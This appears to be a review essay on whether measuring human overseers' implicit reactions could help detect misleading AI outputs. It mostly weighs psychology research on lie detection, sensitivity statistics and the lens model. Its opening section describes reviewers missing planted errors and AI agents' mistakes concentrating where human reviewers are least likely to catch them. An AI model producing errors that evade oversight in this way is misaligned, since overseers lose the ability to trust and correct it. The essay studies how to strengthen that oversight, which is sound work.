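# Can human overseers' implicit reactions improve the detection of AI deception?

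## The claim and how to test it

Deception detection is a field of psychology that studies how people tell lies from truths and how well they do it. In most of its experiments, a sender makes a statement that is either true or a lie, and an observer watches, hears or reads it and says which it was. Observers are right about 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Some psychologists think this figure understates what observers pick up. They think people also react to lies involuntarily, with small changes in reaction time, feeling, skin temperature or blood flow, and that recording these changes could reveal information that the observer's answer does not.

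Whether that is right matters to AI developers because they rely on overseers, people who judge an AI system's outputs in order to train it or to decide whether to trust it. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that developers use these judgments as training signals even though people have limited attention, biases and moral blind spots. Overseers also often cannot easily check the output. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Experts who reviewed the assessments caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Good prose makes checking harder. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to trust fluent, well-structured answers from language models, filled the gaps themselves and had trouble spotting contradictions.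 *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on handing safety research over to AI agents, argues that optimisation concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

The proposal is to measure overseers' implicit reactions as well as question them. If a misleading output produced a faint reaction in a person who approved it anyway, that reaction could be a reason to check the output again.

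Overseers' implicit reactions can help detect AI deception only if the output carries a cue, meaning a feature of a statement or its delivery that differs between lies and truths. *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016) discusses cues such as lack of detail, equivocal language, an uncertain voice and pressed lips. A chatbot's written answer could carry at most the verbal cues. The paper defines a lie as an intentional attempt to convince others of something the speaker believes to be untrue. An AI output can be false without anything resembling that intention, so a reaction to human lies may not carry over to machine errors.

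The overseer's reaction must also contain information that is missing from their explicit judgment. Ten Brinke and colleagues suggest that calling someone a liar is socially risky, so the mind keeps suspicion out of consciousness until being fooled would do more harm than showing distrust. This explanation fits AI oversight poorly. A reviewer who marks a chatbot's answer as false offends nobody, so the suspicion should reach the reviewer's judgment, leaving little for a sensor to recover. However, even people judging strangers on video show a truth bias, a tendency to judge statements true more often than false regardless of their actual truth, as though they were in a live conversation. Perhaps the same habit persists when they read text on a screen.

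### Judgments, measures, reactions and unconscious detection

Sporer and Ulatowska (2021) point out in *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* that researchers disagree even about which procedures to call "indirect" and which "unconscious", so the terms need to be defined.

A direct judgment is an observer's answer when asked whether a statement is a lie. The close counterpart in AI oversight is a rating of accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had raters label sentences with options such as "Accurate", "Inaccurate" and "Unsupported", then reduced the labels to accurate or inaccurate.

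An indirect measure is any other response by the observer that a researcher compares between lies and truths. One example is a 1-to-7 rating of how hard the sender seems to be thinking. The observer gives this rating deliberately, sometimes without knowing that the study concerns lying.

An implicit reaction is an indirect measure that the observer does not give deliberately. For example, ten Brinke and colleagues report that people's skin temperature falls when they watch someone lie.

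Unconscious detection is the stronger claim that such a reaction occurs because the observer's mind tells lies from truths without the observer being aware of it. In one experiment, people were faster at sorting words about lying after a liar's face had flashed up too briefly for them to notice. Their sorting time is an implicit reaction, but other evidence is needed to support the interpretation that they unconsciously knew who had lied. An implicit reaction can also accompany conscious suspicion. For example, an observer's skin temperature could fall when they strongly suspect a lie and would say so.

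### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A researcher needs a common unit to compare an answer with a skin temperature. Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying decisions based on noisy evidence, provides one.

Suppose that every statement leaves the observer with some impression of dishonesty, weak or strong. Lies leave a slightly stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary so much that many truths seem more dishonest than many lies. The observer says "lie" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, called the response criterion. The hit rate is the share of lies that the observer calls lies, and the false alarm rate is the share of truths that the observer calls lies.

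Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average lie and the average truth, in units of the spread over single cases:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The converted hit rate shows how far the observer's threshold is from the average lie, and the converted false alarm rate shows how far it is from the average truth. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the threshold and leaves d', the distance between the average lie and the average truth. When d' = 0, the observer performs at chance.

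The observers whose results Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgements*, pooled called about 47% of lies lies and about 61% of truths true, which means that they called 39% of truths lies. So:

- z(0.47) is about −0.08 and z(0.39) is about −0.28, which gives a d' of about 0.20.
- The criterion, c, is minus the average of the two z values, or about 0.18. Zero would be neutral. A positive value means that the observer wants more than a neutral amount of evidence before saying "lie", and so leans towards "true".
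- With equal numbers of lies and truths, accuracy is the average of 47% and 61%, or 54%.

Bond and DePaulo report a mean d' of 0.24. They calculated d' for each of 207 groups of observers and then averaged the results, which can differ from calculating it from the averaged rates. Removing the truth bias would hardly help these observers, because a d' of 0.20 yields only 54% accuracy even with a neutral criterion.

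The experts who reviewed the AI assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors, a lower hit rate than the 47% for lies. But they raised a false alarm on only 10% of correct outputs, so their d' was about 1.13, more than five times the d' for lies. They missed so many errors partly because they were reluctant to flag outputs. If the bell-curve model holds, a neutral criterion would have let them catch about 71% of the errors, with false alarms on 29% of correct outputs. A developer could move reviewers in that direction without sensors, by telling them to flag more readily. This example shows the practical importance of a criticism in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024), that percent correct mixes up an observer's ability to tell lies from truths with the observer's readiness to say "lie".

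The same calculation works for an implicit reaction once the researcher has turned it into guesses. *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues, 2020) recommends splitting each participant's responses at that participant's median. For skin temperature, a below-median reading after a statement would count as a guess of "lie". The researcher can then calculate hits, false alarms and d' as before, along with single-case accuracy, the share of statements classified correctly.

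### Two quantities called d

Many studies report a "d" without the prime. This is usually Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, but researchers differ in which standard deviation they use.

Meyen and colleagues give an example that involves no psychology. Participants weigh newborn babies without knowing their sex. Girls weigh slightly less than boys on average, but the weights overlap heavily (d' = 0.25), so a participant who guesses each baby's sex from its weight is right only about 55% of the time. If participants instead report the weights, and a researcher averages them for 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys, the difference between the two averages is clear. Both responses come from the same number on the scale, so this doesn't show that reporting weights reveals more about sex than guessing does. The difference is clear because averaging removes the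 noise, which isn't possible for someone who has to classify a single baby.

The two kinds of d can differ widely, as they do in the experiment with the flashed faces. Franz and von Luxburg (2014) reanalysed its data in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*. People responded 4.4 milliseconds faster, on average, when the face matched the word. A single participant's reaction times varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 146.5 milliseconds, and dividing 4.4 by 146.5 gives a d of 0.03. But the original researchers first averaged each of the 66 participants' responses over hundreds of trials, which cancelled most of the noise. The participants' average differences varied by only about 16 milliseconds, and dividing 4.4 by 16 gives a d of roughly 0.27, the figure in the original article.

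Both numbers are correct. The 0.27 measures how consistently the effect appears in participants' averages, and it tends to grow as each participant completes more trials. Only the 0.03 measures how well a single reaction time classifies a single trial, and it corresponds to an accuracy of 50.6%.

The accuracy of direct judgments also looks different depending on how it is measured. Bond and DePaulo put observers' accuracy at a d of about 0.40 when they divide by the spread across judges, compared with their d' of 0.24. Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, objects that advocates of indirect measures quote the unimpressive 54% for direct judgments but a significant d for their own method, when 54% is itself equivalent to a significant d of about 0.4. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 32,776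 lie-or-truth judgments, found that percent correct and sensitivity are almost perfectly correlated, yet lead to very different descriptions of the same people, as poor in absolute terms or as well above chance statistically.

Even large effects leave some ambiguity. Satchell calculates that when lies and truths differ by three standard deviations, their distributions still overlap by 13%, so more than one case in ten could be either.

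| Case | Sensitivity (d') | Single-case accuracy with a neutral criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction times after flashed faces | 0.03 | 50.6% |
| Direct judgments of lies and truths | 0.20 | 54% |
| Guessing a newborn's sex from its weight | 0.25 | 55% |
| Experts reviewing planted errors | 1.13 | 71% |
| A difference of three standard deviations | 3.00 | 93% |

### Four questions for any reaction

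How useful a reaction is for detecting lies depends on four yes-or-no questions, and the answers can differ within a single study.

1. Does the reaction differ, on average, between lies and truths?
2. Is it more sensitive than the direct judgment, or does it add to it?
3. Can it classify single cases?
4. Is it unconscious?

An average difference is the easiest result to show, because with enough trials even a tiny one becomes statistically significant. But it still has to hold for more than a handful of senders. Sporer and Ulatowska note that many studies use only 8 or 10 statements, and some people look shifty whether or not they are lying. In a sample that small, a reaction to two or three such people can be mistaken for a reaction to lies.

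If the reaction has a higher d' than the direct judgment, with both in the same units, it has what Meyen and colleagues call an indirect task advantage. They checked 44 comparisons from 15 influential studies of unconscious perception, all of which had claimed such an advantage, and found a significant one in 8 of the comparisons. A fair test measures the direct judgment as carefully as the reaction. A yes-or-no answer doesn't record how confident the observer was, whereas reaction times are recorded to the millisecond, and researchers often collect far fewer direct judgments than reactions. They may therefore find that direct judgments are "not significantly better than chance" only because they measured them badly.

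A reaction with no advantage over the direct judgment could still have added value if combining the two improves accuracy. That depends on whether they are wrong about different statements. If their errors are independent, the best combination has a sensitivity equal to the square root of the sum of the two squared d' values. For an observer who reports a graded suspicion with a d' of 0.20, an independent reaction of the same strength would raise the combined d' to 0.28 and accuracy from 54% to about 56%. An independent reaction with a d' of 0.03 would leave accuracy at 54%. If the reaction and the judgment reflect the same impression, combining them would not improve accuracy.

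Single-case accuracy matters because an overseer has to accept or reject one output at a time, and because misleading outputs may be rare. Suppose that 50 outputs in 1,000 are misleading and that a measure performs like the average direct judgment. It flags about 24 of the misleading outputs and about 370 of the sound ones, so a flagged output has a 6% chance of being misleading, compared with 5% for any output. Pooling reactions from many observers would help, though slowly. At a d' of 0.03, a hundred observers with independent noise would reach 0.30, or about 56% accuracy. Pooling also removes only the noise that differs between observers, and an honest answer that sounds evasive to one observer is likely to sound evasive to most of the others.

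The last thing to test is whether the reaction is unconscious. An indirect task advantage is a precondition for the usual argument that it is, but does not settle the question, because observers may have a conscious hunch that they were never asked about or that was too weak to act on. Sporer and Ulatowska are more hopeful about indirect measures than Levine is, but they still find almost no independent evidence of unconscious processes in the studies that test whether unconscious thought improves lie detection. The answer matters to an AI developer mainly because of cost. If overseers are aware of their doubts, the developer can ask how confident they are instead of paying for sensors.

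## What meta-analyses say about direct and indirect judgments

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one estimate, usually giving larger studies more weight. Psychologists have pooled studies of direct judgments, of observers' confidence, and of cues in what senders say and do. They report most of the results as a "d", which is a difference divided by a standard deviation, but they don't always use the same kind of standard deviation.

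### Direct judgments

Bond and DePaulo based their 54% on 206 published and unpublished documents, in which 24,483 observers judged 4,435 senders. In a typical study, 41 observers each judged 16 statements by 16 strangers, and each statement lasted less than a minute. The average accuracy of a group of observers ranged from 31% to 73%, but Bond and DePaulo think the occasional high score is most likely due to chance. After allowing for chance, they estimate that the standard deviation in accuracy between studies is only 4.5 percentage points. People whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges and auditors, did no better than other observers who judged the same statements.

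Access to the sender's words made more difference. Observers were right about 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both. In experiments that compared media directly, observers who read transcripts did better than those who watched silent video, and not significantly worse than those who heard the sender. Someone who only reads a statement, like a person checking a chatbot's answer, probably loses little by not seeing a face.

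Some of the studies asked observers to rate honesty on a scale instead of answering yes or no. Bond and DePaulo found a d of 0.34 for these ratings, from 107 groups of observers, and about 0.41 for yes-or-no answers, which doesn't support the idea that people know much more than a yes-or-no answer lets them express. Three earlier, smaller reviews had suggested that they do, with average or median effects between 0.86 and 1.14 for ratings.

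Both figures start from the difference between how honest people seemed when telling the truth and when lying. Bond and DePaulo divided this difference by the standard deviation across observers wherever the original studies allowed. For yes-or-no answers, the difference is about 9 percentage points, because observers judged about 61% of truths and 52% of lies to be true. A d of 0.41 therefore implies a standard deviation of about 22 points. The standard deviation of single yes-or-no answers is about 50 points, which would give a d of only 0.18.

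The spread across observers shrinks as each one judges more statements, because averaging cancels noise, as it did with the reaction times to flashed faces. If an observer judges eight truths, luck alone makes the percentage judged correctly vary by about 17 points. With 32 truths, it varies by about 9. The gap between 0.34 and 0.41 is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because d depends on how many statements each observer judged. There is no sign that rating scales capture any knowledge that is lost in yes-or-no answers.

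### Confidence and Levine's objection

A rating of honesty is still a direct judgment. Much of the early optimism about indirect measures came from a meta-analysis of confidence, *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997). It pooled 18 groups of observers who had judged statements and said how confident they were. Accuracy and confidence were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04, but observers were more confident when judging truths than when judging lies (Levine gives d = 0.30).

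Observers' greater confidence after truths may have a mundane explanation. DePaulo and colleagues also found that confidence rose with observers' tendency to judge statements truthful, whether or not they were. If people feel surer when they answer "true", and they give that answer more often to truths than to lies, they will be more confident after truths even if their confidence adds no information to their answers. But Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, describe the difference in confidence as holding regardless of which answer observers gave. If that is right, a hesitant "true" is somewhat more likely to be a missed lie than a confident "true", and confidence could add information.

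The correlation of 0.04 doesn't rule this out. Each person may be more accurate when confident than when hesitant, even if confident people are no better at detecting lies than hesitant people. Sporer and Ulatowska recommend using confidence to improve discrimination between lies and truths, and cite Smith and Leach's 2019 article *Confidence Can Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions*. Confidence is not an implicit reaction, though, because observers report it deliberately.

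DePaulo and colleagues concluded that indirect measures "hold great promise", partly because observers who seem unable to tell lies from truths when asked directly might still do so indirectly. Levine cites this as an example of comparing a raw percentage for direct judgments with a significance test for indirect ones. The 54% accuracy of direct judgments also passes a significance test easily. In Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, its t statistic (the distance from chance divided by the uncertainty in the estimate) was nearly 40, and about 2 is normally enough for significance. When Levine compares effect sizes instead, the effect is slightly larger for direct judgments, at about 0.40, than for indirect ones, at about 0.30.

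Levine is right that a percentage and a significance test can't be compared. But two effect sizes can be compared only if both are divided by the same kind of spread, and Levine doesn't say which kind was used for the 0.30. If it is the spread across observers, which is common in this field, then confidence does look weaker than the direct judgment. If it is the spread of single confidence ratings, a d of 0.30 corresponds to about 56% accuracy, which is slightly better than the direct judgment's 54%, though neither would be of much practical use.

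In a 2015 book chapter, *New Findings in Nonverbal Lie Detection*, Bond, Levine and Hartwig made a broader comparison by pooling results from a range of indirect measures. By Levine's account, indirect measures did not have systematically larger effects than direct ones. Yes-or-no judgments tended to have larger effects than honesty ratings and most indirect measures, particularly those studied most often. The more favourable results for indirect measures therefore tend to come from fewer studies, which makes their averages less stable.

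This is evidence against a general advantage for indirect tasks, but it provides little evidence on whether indirect responses add information to direct ones. Testing that requires both responses from the same observers to the same statements. Bond and DePaulo excluded indirect measures from their meta-analysis, so anyone who uses their 54% accuracy figure as the benchmark for an indirect measure is also comparing different senders and different lies.

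### Wrong cues or weak cues?

The prospects for indirect measures depend partly on why direct judgments are so poor. *Pitfalls and Opportunities in Nonverbal and Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and Porter, 2010) gives two reasons: people trying to detect lies examine the wrong cues, and the differences between liars and truth tellers are typically small. An unconscious process that used better cues could outperform direct judgments, but it too might have little to detect.

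Hartwig and Bond used the lens model to estimate how much each problem contributes. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the model to describe how people judge something they can't observe directly. An observer judging whether someone is lying relies on cues, much as a doctor diagnosing cancer relies on symptoms. Researchers use the model to compare how strongly each cue is related to the truth with how strongly it is related to the observer's judgment.

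For lie detection, this means correlating each cue with whether the sender is lying and with whether observers think so. In the table below, a positive correlation means that the cue tends to be stronger when the sender is lying, or when observers judge the sender to be lying.

| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with being judged a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Number of details | −0.20 | −0.37 |
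| Direct, engaged manner of speaking | −0.30 | −0.44 |
| Uncertain voice | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Plausibility | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Eye contact | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Seeming competent | −0.02 | −0.59 |

Observers make some large mistakes, such as distrusting people who seem incompetent, although incompetence is almost unrelated to lying in these studies. But they usually interpret cues in the right direction. Across 57 cues, the more strongly a cue was related to lying, the more strongly it was related to observers' judgments (r = 0.59). The correlation was 0.72 across 25 groups of senders for which researchers had measured both relationships in the same study. The two relationships differed mainly in strength, with the average cue having a correlation of about 0.09 with lying and 0.25 with judgments. Observers therefore treat cues as far more informative than they are.

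This is surprising because people's stated beliefs about lying are poor. Hartwig and Bond cite a survey of 58 countries. In 51 of them, avoiding eye contact was the sign of lying that people mentioned most often. Yet eye contact is only weakly related to the judgments people make. Hartwig and Bond conclude that observers rely largely on intuitions they can't report, and that these intuitions are better than their explicit theories.

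That conclusion somewhat supports the idea that people process lies unconsciously. But it also weakens the case for measuring implicit reactions, because people's intuitions already shape their direct judgments. For example, an observer can judge a story to be a lie without being able to explain why it seems unconvincing.

#### How much each problem costs

The lens model also splits accuracy into parts. If the cues in the model capture everything that links judgments to lying, then:

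accuracy = R(lying) × R(judgment) × G

Here accuracy is the correlation between observers' judgments and actual lying. R(lying) measures how well a statistical formula predicts lying from the cues, and R(judgment) measures how well a second formula predicts observers' judgments from the same cues. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if observers give the cues the right relative weights, and 0 if their weights are unrelated to the right ones.

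Hartwig and Bond took the accuracy correlation, 0.21, from Bond and DePaulo. They estimated R(lying) at 0.36 from 59 groups of senders and R(judgment) at 0.63 from 30 groups. They then solved for G:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Changing one number at a time shows where observers lose accuracy:

- If observers weighted the cues perfectly, G would be 1 and accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23.
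- If the cues fully determined their judgments, R(judgment) would be 1 and accuracy would rise to 0.33.
- If lies were as predictable from cues as the things people judge in other lens model studies, where the average is 0.80, accuracy would rise to 0.47.

So the weakness of the cues is the biggest problem, and choosing the wrong ones hardly matters. The middle factor leaves some room for improvement. Observers may apply the same cues inconsistently, or respond to features of the sender that no researcher recorded. A second measurement could help with inconsistency if it averaged out some of the noise in an observer's answer, but asking the same person twice or asking another person might also do this.

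Weak cues limit conscious and unconscious detection alike, because both start from the same statement. A typical set of the cues researchers recorded had a correlation with lying, R(lying), of 0.36. Anyone using those cues could judge single cases with at most about 65% accuracy, whether the response measured was an answer, a skin temperature or a brain signal. This limit varies considerably between studies, with R(lying) ranging from 0.24 to 0.65 in the middle half. Because the cues are weak, Hartwig and Bond expected that encouraging observers to rely on intuition would not substantially improve detection.

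Someone who believes in unconscious detection could reply that people pick up cues that researchers didn't record. The full version of the lens equation has a second term for this:

accuracy = R(lying) × R(judgment) × G + C × √(1 − R(lying)²) × √(1 − R(judgment)²)

C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive if senders who are lying more than their cues suggest also seem more dishonest than their cues suggest, which would happen if observers noticed something the researchers had missed. Hartwig and Bond knew of no lie detection study that had reported C, so they set it to zero in their main calculation. They also tried values of 0.02 to 0.06, the range of averages consistent with lens model studies of other kinds of judgment. With these values, G falls to between 0.73 and 0.86, and unrecorded cues account for at most about a fifth of observers' accuracy.

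Even this version describes only direct judgments. A cue that affected an observer's body without influencing the answer would not appear in it, so we can't use the lens model to rule one out. The value of 0.93 for G is also less precise than it looks, because the 0.21 comes from an effect size that mostly divides by the spread across observers, whereas the other correlations describe differences between senders. The 25 groups of senders for which researchers measured both relationships together are safer evidence that observers mostly use the right cues.

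### Differences between senders

Averages across many cues also hide large differences between people. Sporer and Ulatowska, citing a 2008 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, note that senders differ much more in how detectable they are than observers differ in skill. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) calls senders "matched" if they seem honest when they are honest and dishonest when they lie. "Mismatched" senders are either smooth liars or awkward people who seem shifty while telling the truth. Observers tend to agree about a given sender, so nearly everyone judges the matched senders correctly and the mismatched ones incorrectly.

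This makes small collections of statements unreliable. Suppose that lying has no effect on how believable people seem, and that a researcher picks four liars and four truth tellers at random. The two groups will still typically differ in believability by about 0.7 of the standard deviation between senders. Recruiting more observers makes that difference more statistically significant but doesn't reduce it. The researcher can reduce it by using more senders, or by having each sender both lie and tell the truth.

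Levine uses this argument against a 2020 study in which Stel and colleagues made some observers trusting and others distrustful. The trusting observers judged liars to be more deceitful than truth tellers (d = 1.07). The distrustful observers judged truth tellers to be more deceitful than liars (d = −0.89 in one experiment and −2.09 in another). Stel and colleagues attributed this partly to distrustful observers relying on false beliefs about cues, and took it as support for intuitive processing. Levine replies that cues such as blinking and averted gaze are nearly uninformative, so relying on them should push accuracy towards chance, not far below it. A result that far below chance would require unusual senders.

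The same problem could make an indirect measure falsely appear better than a direct one. If intuitive judgments depend more on a sender's overall manner, as Levine believes, they will do well in a study with mostly matched senders and badly in one with mostly mismatched senders. Levine expects studies with few senders to produce results in both directions that fail to replicate.

Sporer and Ulatowska agree about the small samples but are more hopeful. They think differences in the statements may explain why some replications of positive results failed, and that experiments with many statements of different kinds would be more likely to reveal a real difference in accuracy. Their point applies to much of the literature, including one of Ulatowska's own experiments, which had 101 observers but only two sets of eight statements. An observer who judges eight statements must get at least seven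 right to score statistically better than guessing, so such a study can show a difference between groups without showing that any individual can detect lies.

### Newer evidence on verbal cues

Sporer and Ulatowska's other main criticism is that the claim that cues to lying are weak rests on old research. Hartwig and Bond took their figures for individual cues from a 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, which covered 158 cues. All but four of its studies dated from 1970 to 1997, when researchers mostly studied faces, bodies and voices, and often lies about feelings. Few of the studies examined what senders said. Only six used criteria from criteria-based content analysis, a checklist of features that people expect in accounts of real experiences, such as reported conversations. Four used reality monitoring, a method of checking for the sights, sounds, times and places that real memories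 tend to contain.

Sporer and Ulatowska cite several later meta-analyses with larger effects. These effects compare how strongly a cue appears in true and false accounts, so it is natural to divide by the cue's spread across accounts. That makes them closer to sensitivity, or d', than effects divided by the spread across observers. The median effect across all cues in the 2003 meta-analysis was 0.10. For content criteria, Amado and colleagues found an average effect of 0.40 in 16 studies of children and 0.25 in 46 studies of adults. Hauch and colleagues found that true accounts were longer, with an effect of 0.25.

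These are improvements, but they don't make lies easy to detect. With a neutral criterion, a d of 0.10 corresponds to 52% accuracy, 0.25 to 55% and 0.40 to 58%. An observer can combine several cues, but the lens model already accounts for that. Its R(lying) of 0.36 is equivalent to a d of about 0.77, well above any of these averages for single cues. Hartwig and Bond's conclusion would be undermined if combinations of verbal cues were much more informative than that, but averages for single cues can't show whether they are.

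The evidence on training is a more serious challenge to Hartwig and Bond's argument that teaching people which cues to use would achieve little because they already use the right ones. In 2016, Hauch and colleagues pooled studies of training and found an average effect of 0.73 in eight studies that taught verbal content cues, compared with 0.24 in six that taught nonverbal cues. These effects measure how much training improved observers' performance, so they can't be compared with the effects for cues. Still, a gain of 0.73 is hard to explain if untrained observers were already making nearly full use of what senders said. Perhaps the training taught useful content cues that were largely missing from Hartwig and Bond's data. But the estimate is based on only eight studies and could shrink.

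Luke argued in a 2019 article, *Lessons from Pinocchio*, that estimates of cues to deception may be highly exaggerated. Sporer and Ulatowska also warn that both the older and the newer meta-analyses include many studies with too few participants and are affected by selective reporting and publication bias. Small studies inflate estimates when researchers publish mainly their significant results. For example, a study with 20 liars and 20 truth tellers finds a significant difference only if the observed d is at least about 0.64. If the true effect is 0.10, every significant result in the expected direction is more than six times the true effect.

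The 54% accuracy estimate for direct judgments looks less vulnerable to this. Bond and DePaulo included 73 unpublished documents, and average accuracy did not differ significantly between unpublished studies (53.8%) and published ones (53.2%). If the cue estimates are inflated and the accuracy estimate isn't, statements contain even less information for an indirect measure to recover.

If verbal cues are as strong as Sporer and Ulatowska think, that would answer Levine's claim that there is no reliable signal to detect, but it would raise the limit for direct judgments as much as for indirect measures. Strong verbal cues would help an indirect question that draws attention to content, such as how detailed an account is, more than they would help unconscious detection. Sporer and Ulatowska say that people need intensive training to code content cues reliably, and they cite a recommendation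 of three weeks. Coders also normally have to reread a transcript or take notes, which is conscious work. Sporer and Ulatowska mention one exception, a study in which raters picked up some of the cues with rapid judgments, but it had only five raters, who knew they were looking for lies.

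## Asking observers about something other than lying

Asking observers a different question, such as how hard the sender seems to be thinking, is the easiest indirect measure because it needs no sensor. The assumption is that inventing a story takes more effort than remembering one. Some psychologists treat the results as evidence that observers know more than they can say. In *Detecting the liars* (The Psychologist, 2001), Aldert Vrij called the approach an "implicit lie detection method", although observers give the rating deliberately.

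### Police officers and "thinking hard"

Vrij, Edward and Bull (2001), in *Police officers' ability to detect deceit*, showed 39 police officers videotaped interviews with liars and truth tellers. They randomly assigned some officers to judge whether each interviewee was lying, and the others to judge whether the interviewee had to think hard. According to Sporer and Ulatowska, the study used two sets of 14 clips, each set with seven lies and seven truths, and both groups answered on a 1-to-7 scale.

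Only the officers who judged thinking distinguished lies from truths. Vrij and colleagues also found that only these officers paid attention to behaviours and verbal cues that differed between the liars and the truth tellers. Perhaps the word "lying" brings a stereotype to mind. *Lie detection* (Vrij, 2004) reports that 75% of police officers believe liars look away, although gaze is a poor guide to lying.

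But a result that is significant in one group and not in the other doesn't by itself show that one question works better. Each group had only about 20 officers. If their true ability matched the average for honesty ratings in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis (d = 0.34), a group of that size would show a significant difference only about three times in ten. The nonsignificant result for the direct question is therefore weak evidence that these officers couldn't detect lies when asked directly.

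In *Power and lie detection*, Ulatowska and Cislak (2022) tried the "thinking hard" question with larger groups. They filmed students giving true and false accounts of their work experience in mock job interviews, then showed each observer 12 clips. In an experiment with 214 observers, about half said whether each candidate was lying, and the rest rated how hard the candidate was thinking and how convincing they were. On a 9-point scale, ratings of thinking averaged 4.67 for liars and 4.72 for truth tellers, a tiny difference in the opposite direction to the one expected. Ratings of convincingness didn't distinguish liars from truth tellers either.

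In another experiment, with 200 observers, the "thinking hard" question failed again. Only observers who were asked the direct question and made to feel powerful reliably told lies from truths in both experiments. The researchers had cast them as hiring managers or let them award a prize. The candidates had chosen the job themselves and had two minutes to prepare each account, so the effort of lying may not have shown. If that is why the "thinking hard" question failed, researchers need to know in advance whether lying will look effortful.

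### Discomfort when friends lie

In a 2002 study of same-sex friends by Anderson, DePaulo and Ansfield, people felt less comfortable and more suspicious when they watched a friend lie than when they watched a friend tell the truth, yet their verdicts were no better than chance. Ten Brinke and colleagues cite this in support of unconscious detection. In a 2017 commentary on ten Brinke and colleagues' paper, the psychologists Chris Street and Miguel Vadillo reply that Anderson and colleagues themselves attributed the gap to their scale for verdicts being less sensitive than their scale for feelings.

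A real difference can be harder to detect with yes-or-no answers than with graded ratings. Suppose an observer's impression of dishonesty is slightly stronger for lies than for truths, but the observer has to answer yes or no. Even if the cutoff favors neither answer, the answers preserve only about 80% of the difference, relative to the standard deviation of individual judgments. A researcher would need nearly 1.6 times as many yes-or-no answers as graded ratings to detect the difference with the same reliability. In a small study, that could be enough to produce a statistically significant difference in observers' feelings but not in their verdicts.

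This explanation fits one borderline result better than it fits the whole field, because yes-or-no answers did no worse than honesty ratings in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis. But even without this explanation, the friends study is poor evidence of unconscious detection, because someone who reports feeling suspicious is aware of the suspicion and has come close to answering the direct question.

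### Hidden knowledge or focused attention?

Researchers have two main explanations for why an indirect question might sometimes work better. One is that observers sense that something is wrong but can't state what they know. A direct question makes them consult their explicit beliefs about liars, which are inaccurate, while a question about something else lets their answers reflect what they sensed.

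Vrij describes a finding that fits this explanation. When 99 police officers judged videotaped interviews with real suspects, they were right 65% of the time. The more accurate officers more often said they relied on "gut feeling". However, the officers were judging directly whether the suspects were lying, so their verdicts already reflected their gut feelings.

Street and Vadillo (2016), in *Can the unconscious boost lie detection accuracy?*, argue that the usual method is circular. The researcher picks a behaviour already known to differ between liars and truth tellers, such as thinking hard, has observers rate it, and then counts a rating of "thinking hard" as a judgment of "lie". If liars do think harder, accurate ratings will separate them from truth tellers even if the observer knows nothing about lying, consciously or unconsciously, because the researcher supplies the link between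 thinking hard and lying. This would also explain why pooled results for indirect measures are so mixed. Street and Vadillo note that measures did well when they used informative cues, such as how cooperative the sender seemed, and badly when they used cues such as whether the sender's face was shielded.

*The Focal Account* (Street and Richardson, 2015) offers the other explanation. People who judge lying directly attend to several behaviours, which can point in different directions. For example, a sender may seem to be thinking hard, which suggests a lie, but not seem tense, which suggests the truth. An indirect question removes the conflict by focusing attention on one behaviour. Accuracy rises if the researcher has chosen a behaviour that helps distinguish lies from truths.

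Street and Richardson illustrate this with one cue that is right 75% of the time and another that is right 60% of the time. If the cues are independent, and the observer guesses whenever they conflict:

- Both cues are right in 0.75 × 0.60 = 45% of cases.
- Both are wrong in 0.25 × 0.40 = 10% of cases.
- They conflict in the remaining 45%, and guessing gets half of these right, or 22.5%.

The observer is right 67.5% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who uses only the better cue. With this way of resolving conflicts, accuracy is always the average of the two cues' accuracies, even if the cues are correlated, so adding a worse cue always lowers it.

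The guessing assumption matters a lot. An observer who knew which cue was better could follow it without losing accuracy. With three independent cues that were each right 75% of the time, following the majority would give 84% accuracy. Street and Richardson accept that many weak cues can help when they agree. Their explanation requires people to combine cues badly, but they acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how people handle conflicting cues.

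#### Testing the focal account

Street and Richardson first had two groups, of 37 and 28 observers, rate 18 speakers on how hard they were thinking and how tense they were. The observers didn't know that the study was about lying. In the larger group, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.46, so speakers who seemed to be thinking harder also tended to seem more tense, but a speaker could easily be rated high on one and low on the other.

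In the main test, 62 observers knew that some speakers were lying and judged whether each of 12 statements was a lie or the truth. While watching, some continuously rated how hard the speaker was thinking, and others rated how tense the speaker was. Those who focused on the behaviour that pointed more towards honesty judged more statements to be true.

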